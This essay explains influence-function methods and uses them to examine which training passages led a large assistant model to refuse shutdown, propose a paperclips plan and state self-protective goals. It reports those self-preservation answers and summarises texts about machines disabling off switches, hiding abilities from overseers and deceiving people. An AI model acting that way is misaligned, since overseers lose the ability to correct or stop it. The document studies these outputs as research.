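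**Corrected eigenvalues.** Assuming that inputs and slopes are independent is crude, and EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error. A and S each have a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives one direction per weight in the layer. The approximate curvature matrix is diagonal along these directions, like the matrix in the two-weight example.

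K-FAC takes the curvature along a paired direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues, so if these are 4 and 0.5, it uses 2. But if the layer's output slopes tend to be large when its inputs are, the true curvature might be 6. EK-FAC estimates the curvature by projecting sampled gradients onto the direction and averaging their squares, which gives 6 in this example. The influence calculation then rotates the query gradient into these directions, divides each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back, as before.

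The correction is particularly useful for language models because the gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens. For a passage of 512 tokens, the curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were unrelated, and 512² times if they were identical. Directions linked to grammar are probably closer to the first case and directions linked to the topic of a text closer to the second. EK-FAC captures this difference by measuring the eigenvalues with gradients summed over the entire passage. Some error remains because the directions still come from K-FAC, which treats tokens as independent.

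EK-FAC uses a lot of memory. In the example layer, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up about five times as much space as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting A and S into two blocks each and dropping the entries that link the blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, the same kind of split slightly reduced agreement with full EK-FAC.

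Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, a passage's score is a sum of contributions from each layer. The passage's gradient is also a sum over its tokens, so the score can be split by token and the most influential parts of the passage shaded. This shading is only approximate, because the gradient at one token reflects the text before and after it. The highlight also falls on the token just before the one the model was learning to predict. In a sentence about President George Washington, for example, "President" is highlighted because the model is learning to predict "George".

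### How well EK-FAC matches the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues compared three estimators with the PBRF: EK-FAC, LiSSA, and the plain dot product that leaves out the curvature matrix. They began with small networks, where they could compute the PBRF accurately. For each of ten test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. EK-FAC and LiSSA did better than the dot product on every task. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries.

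They repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including the shutdown and paperclips exchanges and the one about how inflation is measured. Again, EK-FAC was competitive with LiSSA, and both did better than the dot product.

This is good evidence that the curvature correction matters and that EK-FAC is an adequate substitute for LiSSA, but weaker evidence that the rankings researchers read are accurate. The correlation is an average over five queries, so we can't tell from it how well the method did on the shutdown answer. It also comes from 500 random passages, while the passages of interest are the handful at the top of a list of millions, and a method can order typical passages well and still misrank the ones at the top. The researchers could only approximate the PBRF, using a large number of training steps. They also didn't run the test on the 52-billion-parameter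 model, which produced the result about HAL and for which they used the coarser version of EK-FAC.

EK-FAC's top-ranked passages also look more relevant than the dot product's. Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 random passages on the 810-million-parameter model with both methods. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top passage was a motivational talk about the 300 Spartans that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the answer. The dot product's was a transcript of a video on paper crafts, with no visible connection to shutdown. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50.

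If we judge an influence method by whether its results look sensible, we may favour methods that confirm what we expected. But if a method ranks something like a craft tutorial highest for every query, it is probably picking up stiff directions that affect all text, as happened with passage A in the example.

### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

EK-FAC is one of several estimators in current use. They differ in how they handle curvature, which effect they try to estimate, and whether they have to repeat the compute-heavy part for each query.

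| Method | Curvature | Effect it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignored | One small, plain training step on the passage | One gradient per passage |
| TrackStar | Estimated from compressed gradients | A small change in the passage's weight, adjusted for the size of its gradient | One gradient per passage, plus a pass to fit the curvature |
| EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, with corrected eigenvalues | The PBRF | One gradient per passage, plus two passes to fit the curvature |
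| MAGIC | Follows the actual training steps | Retraining the same model with the same random choices | Three to five times the cost of training, for every query |

Gradient similarity is the plain dot product, often divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The division stops passages with huge gradients from dominating the list. In the two-weight example, it would make A and B tie, since both pushes make the same angle with the query gradient. That is better than ranking A first, but the score still doesn't reflect that B's direction is easier to move in. *Steering by Influence* uses the same uncorrected score as a baseline to isolate what the curvature matrix adds.

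Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to trace facts. It first divides each gradient entry by the typical gradient size for that entry's weight, which the training algorithm has already recorded. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, corrects for curvature in this smaller space, and scales the result to unit length. The compressed gradients are small enough to store, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them for any later query. TrackStar also covers attention weights, which the 2023 study left out. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that compression would work well, because the curvature correction makes most directions about equally important and a small projection might lose too many of them.

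TrackStar's curvature estimate is unusual because it mixes the gradients of the training text with those of the queries. Chang and colleagues found that the top-ranked passages often just matched the format of the questions. Mixing in the queries makes the method discount whatever the queries have in common, such as a shared template. The queries made up 90 percent of the mix in one experiment and 99 percent in another.

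Discounting what the queries have in common makes sense for facts, because the shared template is irrelevant to the fact being traced. For self-preservation responses, it could backfire. If every query is a prompt about shutdown followed by a refusal, the queries share an expressed wish to keep running, and TrackStar might discount the directions we want to trace. A more varied set of queries, such as one that includes factual questions and ordinary requests, would reduce the problem.

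In their study of grammar, Dai and colleagues combined EK-FAC with a similar adjustment for size. They divided each score by the length of the passage's gradient, measured with the curvature correction, so that a passage can't rank high just because its gradient is large. The adjusted score no longer estimates the effect of one extra copy of the passage, so it is useful for ranking passages but not for measuring how much any of them mattered.

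Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction because the correction requires another pass over the training data and, in their experience, did not clearly improve attribution. Their experience may not generalize, since their models were much smaller than those of the 2023 study and they worked with compressed gradients. The section on reliability covers how often each of these estimators finds the right text.

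### Differentiating through the training run

The methods above use only the finished model, whereas unrolled methods go back through the training run. Training is a series of small updates, each of which depends on the model's current weights and the passages in that step's batch. In principle, we can therefore calculate exactly how the final answer depends on the weight given to any passage at any step.

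*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes a passage's influence on an answer by working backwards through training. It starts with the gradient of the answer with respect to the final weights. It then reloads the model as it was one step earlier, along with the batch used in the next update, and calculates how much each passage in that batch contributed to the answer through that update. It also calculates the gradient of the answer with respect to the earlier weights, then repeats the procedure one step further back. A passage's influence is the sum of its contributions over the entire run. SOURCE, an earlier method from 2024, approximates this calculation.

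Training a model twice on the same data with different random starting weights produces two different models, and no attribution method could predict that difference from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore use a different target. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and estimate how that specific model would have turned out if some passages had been missing. This is close to what people usually want to know about a surprising answer, since they saw it from one particular model.

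To test the method, they removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and repeated this for many random subsets. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss, called the linear datamodeling score. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, because it also extrapolates along a straight line.

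MAGIC's disadvantage is that it has to go back through training separately for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as the original run. It can still be the faster method for a single query on a small model. On the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes for one query, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while EK-FAC's barely grows. Tracing one refusal through the pretraining of a 52-billion-parameter model with MAGIC would take several times as much compute as the pretraining did.

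*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to share computation among queries. A single backward trip can handle any weighted sum of queries with no more computation than one query. The method therefore uses a small number of informative combinations and reconstructs the individual influences from the results. On a 92-million-parameter language model, this was more accurate than the available alternatives for the same number of trips. Contrasts like refusal minus consent are also weighted sums, so each needs only one trip.

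It is less clear that the backward calculation works for long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to an entire run of 30,518 steps on an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Almost 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but they were close to useless, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.22 and 0.17.

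The scores were much more accurate over short stretches of training. Over windows of 100 steps on a 152-million-parameter model, they predicted the results of retraining with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99, while gradient similarity calculated at a single point in training had correlations close to zero on the same tests. But scores for a 100-step window cover only what the model learned in those steps, so they can't show where in pretraining a model picked up its ideas about what a threatened computer would say.

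Lee and colleagues also found that when they changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of individual passages had almost no correlation with the old one (0.09 at most). The ranking of types of data stayed similar across these changes, and worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently had the most influence, whether helpful or harmful. If large language models behave the same way, a second model trained on the same corpus might rank a different scene first for the shutdown query, and we should put more trust in the kind of passage near the top than in any single passage.

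## Searching the training corpus for influential passages

With EK-FAC, preparing the answer's side of the calculation takes little computation. We then have to calculate one gradient for every passage we want to score, and a pretraining corpus has far too many passages to score them all.

### The cost of a full search

We compute a passage's gradient by running the model over the passage and then working backwards through its layers. Pretraining does the same for every passage in the corpus, so scoring the whole corpus takes about as much computation as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues put the cost at millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a straightforward search would incur that cost again for each new query. Saving the gradients doesn't help, because they are so large that loading them from disk takes longer than recomputing them.

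Later work has not removed the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their largest model on only 5.6 billion tokens but still scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the full corpus. When they traced facts, they knew which sentences contained each fact and added those to the sample. Someone tracing a model's refusal to be shut down doesn't know which sentences to add.

Other researchers look for substitutes for the gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that gradients would give. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training text whose internal representations most resemble the output's, instead of estimating influence. It calls this a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

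Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation: scoring only passages that share words with the query, and scoring a large random sample of passages for many queries at once.

### Filtering by shared words

The filter is a variant of BM25 that Grosse and colleagues call TF-IDF. It gives every token in the query a weight that depends on how rare the token is:

weight = log(1 + (C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5))

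Here C is the number of passages in the corpus and c is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million passages, a token that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and one that appears in 1,000 has a weight of 9.2. A passage's score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains, counting each token once. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages and computed influence only for those.

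Filtering by shared words makes the search feasible but biases its result. In the shutdown exchange, most of the weight goes to rarer words such as "consent" and "experiment". A story about a sailor clinging to a wreck may contain neither, so the filter would discard it before anyone computed its influence, even if it had taught the model much about how someone who wants to live talks. The copying account predicts that the influential passages share words with the answer, while the imitation account predicts that many don't. A search that admits only passages with shared words therefore favours the copying account.

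The filter also makes comparisons harder to interpret. If two queries produce different lists, the model may have drawn on different text for each, or the filter may have let through different candidates. Comparing a small model with a large one has a similar problem, since their lists would both come from the same 10,000 passages, and the filter would already have removed most of the abstract matches that might distinguish the models.

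The filtered search still found some passages that were more than keyword matches. With the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result for the shutdown query was a monologue about living with chronic illness.

### Scanning unfiltered text for many queries

A passage's gradient doesn't depend on which answer we are tracing, so we can compute it once, take its dot product with the prepared gradients of many queries, and throw it away. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching. The prepared query gradients have to stay in memory throughout the scan, and each is about as large as the part of the model under study, so only a handful would fit.

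Grosse and colleagues solved this by compressing the query gradients. Within one layer, a gradient is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each token in the query contributes a table formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and the gradient is the sum of these tables, so a short query's gradient has few pieces. Multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix means the result no longer has exactly this structure, but they found that 32 such pieces (a rank-32 approximation) still reproduced the influence scores with negligible error, including for the shutdown query on the 52-billion-parameter model. The earlier example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs then requires storing 160,000 numbers per query instead of 4 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory and can be processed in one scan.

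Even so, they could scan only a fraction of the corpus. To choose how much, they estimated how many random passages it would take to find ten that scored at least as high as the word filter's top ten. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens, in the rest of their experiments.

With that target, the random scan finds passages about as influential as the filter does, without the bias towards shared words. It may still miss the most influential passages in the corpus, and Grosse and colleagues think they probably missed some stronger than the ones they show. The scene with HAL therefore ranked first among the passages they sampled, not necessarily in the whole corpus.

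### What a score means

An influence score is a change in log-probability, so we exponentiate it to get the effect on the answer's probability. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.72, and a score of 0.1 means it would multiply it by about 1.11. These are estimates for a small adjustment to the finished model, with the limits described in the previous section.

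On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. For the sixty-token answer in the earlier illustration, a passage with a score of 0.1 would raise the log-probability only from about −42 to −41.9. If the scores add, as the formula assumes, about seven such passages would double the answer's probability, and 46 would make it a hundred times more probable.

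Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned the answers they examined from many training passages combined, not from one or a handful. On this evidence, one extra copy of the HAL scene would make the refusal slightly more likely, as would a great many other passages, but it would be wrong to say that the model refused because it had read about HAL.

Scores can be much higher for small models, so we can't call a score high or low without knowing which model it is for. When a user asked the assistant for false information about Canada's prime minister, it named Justin Bieber and said he had made Nickelback the official government band. For the 810-million-parameter model, a blog post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57 for this answer, which means that one more copy would make the answer 13 times as probable. The passage that Grosse and colleagues show for the 52-billion-parameter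 model scored 0.096. In all five examples where they print a score for both models, the smaller model's score is higher by a factor of 2 to 27.

### The heavy tail

Most passages have almost no influence on a given answer, and a few have far more than the rest. Grosse and colleagues fitted several standard distributions to the 500 highest influence scores from a scan of 5 million passages, and a power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law, each time the score doubles, the number of passages scoring at least that high falls by the same factor.

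The fitted exponent for the shutdown query was 2.28. Grosse and colleagues state that the variance of such a distribution is infinite, which is true if 2.28 is the exponent of the probability density:

density at x ∝ x^(−2.28), so the share of passages scoring above x ∝ x^(−1.28)

Under this reading, passages at least twice as influential are 2^1.28, or about 2.4, times rarer, and passages at least ten times as influential are about 19 times rarer. (The formula printed in the paper applies the exponent to the share above x instead. That would make the first figure 4.9 and the variance finite, contradicting the claim about variance.)

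Any real set of scores has a finite variance, so in practice the claim of infinite variance means that the measured variance keeps growing as the scan gets longer, because occasionally a passage turns up that outweighs thousands of earlier ones. If the power law continued to hold beyond the scanned passages, a scan ten times as long would typically contain a passage about six times as influential as the most influential one found so far. That estimate extrapolates well past the data, but it suggests that the top of the list depends a good deal on which passages happened to be in the sample.

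The heavy tail also appears in responses that aren't about self-preservation. The exponent was 2.1 for one version of the paperclips query and 2.57 for the completion "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", so both distributions also have infinite variance.

Grosse and colleagues also directly measured how concentrated influence was among passages. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages held between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That is very unequal, but 1 percent of a 10-million-passage scan is 100,000 passages, and the other 99 percent held between about half and nine-tenths of the total. The researchers call this measure crude and suspect that it understates the concentration. Many passages may raise or lower the answer's probability more or less at random, in ways that would cancel out. Counting only the increases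 would then overstate the importance of these passages.

### Passages whose influence sits on a few tokens

When Grosse and colleagues split the scores by token, they noticed that passages with nearly all their influence on a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They measured this with a ratio:

sparsity = √(a₁² + a₂² + …) / (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the influences of the individual tokens. If the influence is spread evenly over all 512 tokens, the ratio is 0.04. If one token carries everything, it is 1. Two tokens with equal shares give 0.71 and three give 0.58. Grosse and colleagues treated any passage with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious, and unless they note otherwise, the top passage they show is the top one that passed this filter.

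The researchers don't know whether the discarded passages are errors. The method's approximations may occasionally give a single token a score that is much too high, or the influence may be real, since a passage can teach a model something through one word. In the earlier example about George Washington, most of the useful learning happens where the model has to predict "George". This is harder to imagine for a 58-word refusal, where no single token carries the content.

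If the discarded passages are real influences, the filter biases the results in the opposite direction from the word search. Under the weakest form of copying, we would expect passages that matter only because of one shared word, and the filter is most likely to remove these. The remaining list would then look more thematic than the true one. For several queries, Grosse and colleagues publish summaries of the full lists with the sparse passages marked, so a reader can check how much the filter removed.

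### Asking a language model to judge passages

A much cheaper method is to have a language model read each passage and rate how likely it is to have encouraged the behaviour. Conmy mentions a price of 8 cents per million input tokens for the open model Gemma 3 27B in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. At that price, reading the 5 billion tokens of the 2023 scan would cost about 400 dollars, not counting the instructions and the ratings. This method doesn't require access to the traced model's weights.

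Searching the corpus can work better than influence functions when the cause is visible in the text. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to pick 6,000 documents to remove, then retrained the model.

| Method | Share of the planted documents found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
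|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Model activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* also reports that removing the training data that a probe flagged cut a harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Gradient-based methods and language model judges achieved smaller reductions, and the probe, once trained, cost a tenth as much to use.

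Rosser and Lee got very different results for behaviours that emerged from ordinary fine-tuning, such as heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training documents with the judge and the other methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, no method did better than removing documents at random. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing a tenth of the data did not make the model say such things less often. Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If so, the fine-tuning data contained few responsible documents for any method to find.

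Conmy shows that a model can learn a trait from training data in which a judge finds little sign of it. He fine-tuned a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. The Qwen model tends to repeat Chinese state positions on sensitive topics, but a judge flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers as touching on them. With those removed, the Llama model still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with about 1 percent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the training answers came from a model prone to expressions of despair. Combining the verdicts of several judge runs removed almost twice as many answers as a single run, but the fine-tuned model's average score for negative emotion fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly say in *GhostBusters* that judges can work well when the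 behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data.

These experiments concern fine-tuning, but there is a related problem with pretraining text about shutdown. A judge rates passages against a description the researcher writes, so if we ask for text in which a machine resists being switched off, it will return stories and essays about AI, whether or not they affected the model. It will miss the passage about the sailor on the wreck. *LoRIF* (2026) uses a language model to grade the passages its gradient method retrieves, and cautions that these grades measure semantic relevance, not causal influence.

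A judge is more useful after an influence search than in place of one. It can label the top few hundred passages by theme, along with a few hundred random passages from the scan. If AI-themed text makes up a large share of the first group and a tiny share of the second, that is a finding about the model that doesn't depend on which passage ranked first.

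## Reading the passages behind answers about shutdown and power

Grosse and colleagues published the passages that ranked highest on their 52-billion-parameter model, so anyone can check what kind of text they are. They give ten for the refusal to be shut down, five for the paperclips plan and one for the answer about becoming super intelligent. Each passage is a 512-token slice of the corpus, about a page long, cut without regard to where documents begin and end, so some contain parts of two unrelated documents.

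### Ten passages for the refusal

The table lists the ten passages for the shutdown answer, with the most influential first.

| Place | Passage | Link to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer HAL behind | A machine talks with people about parting |
| 2 | A man dying of thirst in the desert meets a snake | Someone is close to death |
| 3 | A circle, a triangle and a square discuss creatures that live on a line | Little beyond talk of what it takes to exist |
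| 4 | A commentator attacks a US intelligence report on jihadist groups | The phrase "the continuation of" |
| 5 | A file of stock replies for a chatbot | A machine answers questions about its feelings |
| 6 | Aliens tell a human that they are deciding whether humanity may live | Survival, and the phrase "continue existing" |
| 7 | A household AI will not unlock the front door for its owner | A machine refuses a request |
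| 8 | A car dealer loses a truck to a buyer with a worthless voucher | None that is obvious |
| 9 | Forum users question a machine visitor from space | A machine speaks, partly about consent |
| 10 | A writer argues that the state cannot force anyone to donate bone marrow or carry a pregnancy | A right to refuse, and the phrase "do not consent" |

A machine speaks in four of the passages: the HAL scene, the chatbot file, the household story and the forum thread. Two others, about the man in the desert and the aliens, are about survival. One is about consent, but for human bodies. The remaining three (the shapes, the intelligence report and the truck) share little with the answer except some words. Another reader might sort a few of them differently. For example, the aliens' passage is also science fiction, and the forum thread touches on both survival and consent.

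No machine in the ten passages refuses to be switched off. The chatbot even tells users that it has no fear and can't feel anger. The household AI overrules its owner for his own good but shows no interest in its own survival. The closest match is in the forum thread, where one participant offers a copy of its memory and personality and stresses that the offer is voluntary. It asks for a copy in return, for safekeeping, provided this would not interfere with its "continued function".

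Two unrelated passages, the shapes and the intelligence report, rank third and fourth, above three of the four passages with a talking machine. The intelligence report may rank this high because the measure covers the whole answer, and parts of the report and the answer have similar wording. The report contains the words "dependence on the continuation of", and the assistant said that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment".

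### What HAL does in the top passage

The top passage comes from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It is not the scene in the film of *2001* where HAL, having killed most of its crew, pleads with the last astronaut as he disconnects it. The search result doesn't show that the assistant learned to refuse shutdown from that scene.

The scene it found is much quieter. The crew is about to leave HAL's ship, and HAL is running the countdown. HAL tells the scientist Chandra that it enjoys working with human beings, and he replies that they will still be working together from millions of kilometres away. HAL reports on the ship's systems, says it is sorry they cannot stay, and asks for some of the reasons "in order of importance". Chandra promises to explain later and tells it to proceed with the countdown. HAL doesn't answer, and the slice ends there. The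 only threat of shutdown comes from Curnow, a crew member who keeps his hand near the cutoff switch.

In their introduction, Grosse and colleagues write that HAL expresses loneliness and pleads with the crew to stay. Both descriptions go a little beyond the passage. The loneliness is Curnow's guess, and he also wonders whether HAL is imitating Chandra. HAL comes closest to pleading in the question about reasons. Grosse was more exact in his talk, where he said that HAL is not trying to prevent a shutdown in this passage, though he still said that HAL expresses loneliness.

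The passage resembles the answer mostly in manner. In both, a courteous machine receives bad news from the people in charge, expresses regret, and mentions what it enjoys. HAL's "I enjoy working with human beings" is phrased much like the assistant's "I enjoy living and learning". The assistant's refusal is only a small part of what the score measures, so the HAL passage could rank first because of its effect on the other sentences.

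The more familiar HAL appears in the list only indirectly. In a different story, the household AI tells its owner, "I'm sorry, Sam. I can't let you do that", which echoes HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors in the film of *2001*. The writer expected readers to recognise the joke. A model could learn how fictional computers refuse from the many jokes, parodies and retellings of that scene without seeing the original.

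The passage about the man in the desert ranks second. He decides he is about to die and resolves to face death bravely. Then the snake leaves him alone, he wets his throat with wiper fluid, and he tries to call for help. Grosse and colleagues consider this a striking case of abstract generalisation, because the wish not to be shut down seems to come from a text about a human's survival instinct.

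A third passage, a dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill person's body and mind, often appears beside these two. The study's opening figure shows it with HAL and the man in the desert, and the introduction calls it the third sequence, so readers can easily mistake it for the third-ranked passage. It came from the word-filtered search described earlier. In the unfiltered scan, the conversation between shapes ranked third.

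### Mostly science fiction about AI?

Grosse and colleagues write that the influential passages for shutdown "largely" consist of science fiction in which an AI behaves in a humanlike or lifelike way, often with some desire for self-preservation. Only three of the ten passages clearly fit the first half of this description: HAL, the household AI and, if role-play on a forum counts as fiction, the machine visitor. Including the chatbot file and the aliens would make five. About three passages show some concern with staying alive, and only one of those has a machine in it.

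The summary may describe a longer list than the one printed. The caption to the ten passages is more cautious and refers to "many" passages about survival instincts and interactions with AI systems. Anthropic's short account of the study also mentions survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. Both descriptions fit the published evidence better than the summary does.

Four passages out of ten is still far more than chance would produce. Grosse and colleagues do not report how common talking machines are in the corpus, but even if one passage in a hundred featured one, which is surely too high for ordinary web text, ten random passages would include four or more only about twice in a million tries. The same calculation would be less convincing for survival and consent, because those themes are common and can be read into many passages. A reader could connect even the truck dealer's story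 to consent, since it depends on whether both parties agreed to the sale.

The large model's passages share few words with the answer, though four of the ten in the table contain a short phrase from it: "I enjoy", "the continuation of", "continue existing" and "do not consent". The best passages resemble the answer much more in meaning than in wording, and some of the shared wording would occur by chance in any page of English. Shared words also can't fully explain the passages' influence, because the same ten English passages still raised the answer's probability on this model after Grosse and colleagues translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish.

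### Paperclips and the people who write about them

None of the five passages for the paperclips plan comes from a novel or short story. The top passage is from an essay about a computer game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. The essayist uses the game to show how far an AI's values might be from ours. The second is a technical page from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The third comes from an interview with Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce about abolishing suffering.

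In the fourth passage, a writer speculates that a machine might develop a motive for self-preservation and hide its abilities until it was safe from human intervention. The rest of that passage is about climate change and inequality. The fifth passage is an essay on why an AI with almost any goal would try to build up its capacity and remove obstacles. Its example is a machine that would want to turn every atom in the universe into paperclips.

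Grosse and colleagues say the top passages for this answer, and for the one about becoming super intelligent, are almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Of the five they printed for paperclips, the last two fit that description and the essay about the game comes close. The simulation argument and the interview are not about AI risk. Grosse said in his talk that the top twenty were all things like posts from LessWrong, a forum known for discussing AI risk, and that many of them discussed the paperclip thought experiment. Passages six to twenty may well be more on topic than the top five, but the list of twenty is not public.

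The two odd passages are related to the rest because the same small group of writers has discussed simulated worlds, posthuman minds and runaway machines, often in the same vocabulary. One of them, Bostrom, made the paperclip thought experiment famous, and the study cites his 2014 book for it. A model that learns a little more about how these writers argue may become more likely to produce the paperclips plan. This is a guess, but it would explain why a page on probability and simulated observers could outrank an article on machines that resist human control.

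Text like this would explain the strangest parts of the plan, which are defending the factory against a shutdown and continuing until the resources run out. Both are part of the thought experiment, and the fifth passage gives the reasoning behind them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

For the question "What are your goals?", Grosse and colleagues print one passage from the full ranking. It comes from an article about the risks of superintelligent machines, whose writer makes an argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell is known for. A machine with a purpose will try to preserve itself, although nobody told it to, because it can't achieve the purpose if it is dead. A robot told only to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. The writer then argues that some proposed safeguards, such as sealing the machines behind a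 firewall or switching them off, are inadequate.

This article is the closest match in theme among the published passages. The assistant said it wanted resources to survive and would defend itself against humans, and the article explains why a machine might do both. But the article is a third-person warning, so if it taught the model this answer, the model must have turned a description of what a dangerous machine would want into a first-person statement of goals. Grosse and colleagues allow for this, attributing the role-play partly to examples of such behaviour and partly to explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave.

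The published lists suggest that the two answers about power draw more on descriptive passages, and the refusal to be shut down draws more on scenes. The prompts may explain this difference. The shutdown prompt puts the assistant in a scene common in fiction, where someone with power over it delivers bad news and waits for a reply. The paperclips prompt requests a plan and mentions a type of agent that appears mostly in essays. The question about goals fits less well, because it puts the assistant in a conversation but the answer was still traced to an article. We can't say much more from three queries, one of them represented by a single passage.

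Grosse and colleagues also looked at which parts of the network carried the influence for this query. They ranked passages by their influence through the lower, middle or upper third of the layers alone. To save computation, they did this only for the 10,000 passages that scored highest in the original scan.

| Layers used for the ranking | Top passage for "What are your goals?" |
|---|---|
| Upper third | A management text about organisations that learn quickly enough to "survive and thrive" |
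| Middle third | The article about the coffee-fetching robot |
| Lower third | A page of fragments about the future, including faked video, a rogue AI and human evolution |

A passage was influential in the upper layers because its wording resembled the assistant's phrase "survive and thrive", while the article was influential in the middle layers because of its theme. The same pattern appeared for the query about how inflation is measured. For the role-playing queries in general, the most influential passages had most of their influence in the middle layers and some in the lower and upper layers.

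This helps explain why the published lists are so mixed. A score for the whole network adds a passage's influence on the exact wording to its influence on the general idea, so a passage can rank high for either reason. An analyst who wants to know which ideas led to an answer could report a middle-layer ranking beside the full one. Reporting only the middle-layer ranking would be risky, because it would remove much of the evidence for copying before anyone had looked at it.

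### The case against copying

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating a kind of character. To support this, they first have to rule out that it stitched the answers together from existing sentences, and then that it worked them out by planning.

As evidence against copying, they report that they saw no near-identical sentences in the training text for any of the three answers. They argue that they would probably have found such sentences, because one of their searches keeps the passages that share the most words with the query. They also looked at many other answers from the assistant and, apart from famous quotations, found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph.

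To check whether the method could detect copying, the researchers ran the unfiltered scan on six well-known texts that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address, the opening of *Anna Karenina* and Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". The top passages always contained the exact quotation, which suggests that when a model is reciting, the scan ranks its sources highest.

That test works well for famous texts but less well for obscure ones. If a scan covers 1 percent of the corpus, it will almost certainly include a quotation with a thousand copies, but it has only a 1 percent chance of including a sentence that occurs once. For rare sentences, the argument therefore depends on the search by shared words. That search would very likely catch a copy of the whole answer, since the copy would contain all the words used in the filter. It would be less reliable for a single borrowed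 sentence, because pages with more of the answer's other rare words could push a page containing only "I do not consent to being shut down" out of the 10,000 candidates.

It therefore looks very unlikely that the model copied whole passages. It also looks unlikely that it pieced its answers together from single sentences, though the evidence against this is weaker. An exact-match search of the entire corpus, like the one *OLMoTrace* runs for the OLMo models, would settle the question in seconds. Grosse and colleagues add that the model could have memorised text in subtler ways that they could not detect.

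### The case against planning

The argument against planning is weaker, and Grosse and colleagues call it weak. They base it on seeing no passages about complex plans near the top of the lists, but they acknowledge that such passages might not appear there even if the model were planning.

Whether they saw none depends on what we count. The household AI in seventh place on the shutdown list freezes its owner's bank cards and applies for a job in his name. It also emails his manager to say that his grandmother has died, after estimating a 0.4 percent chance that the manager would check. This is a fairly elaborate plan to pursue an objective that the owner chose when he set the AI up. The paperclips list includes a passage about a machine that hides its abilities until it is safe to reveal them, and an essay on why almost any goal leads to the same intermediate steps.

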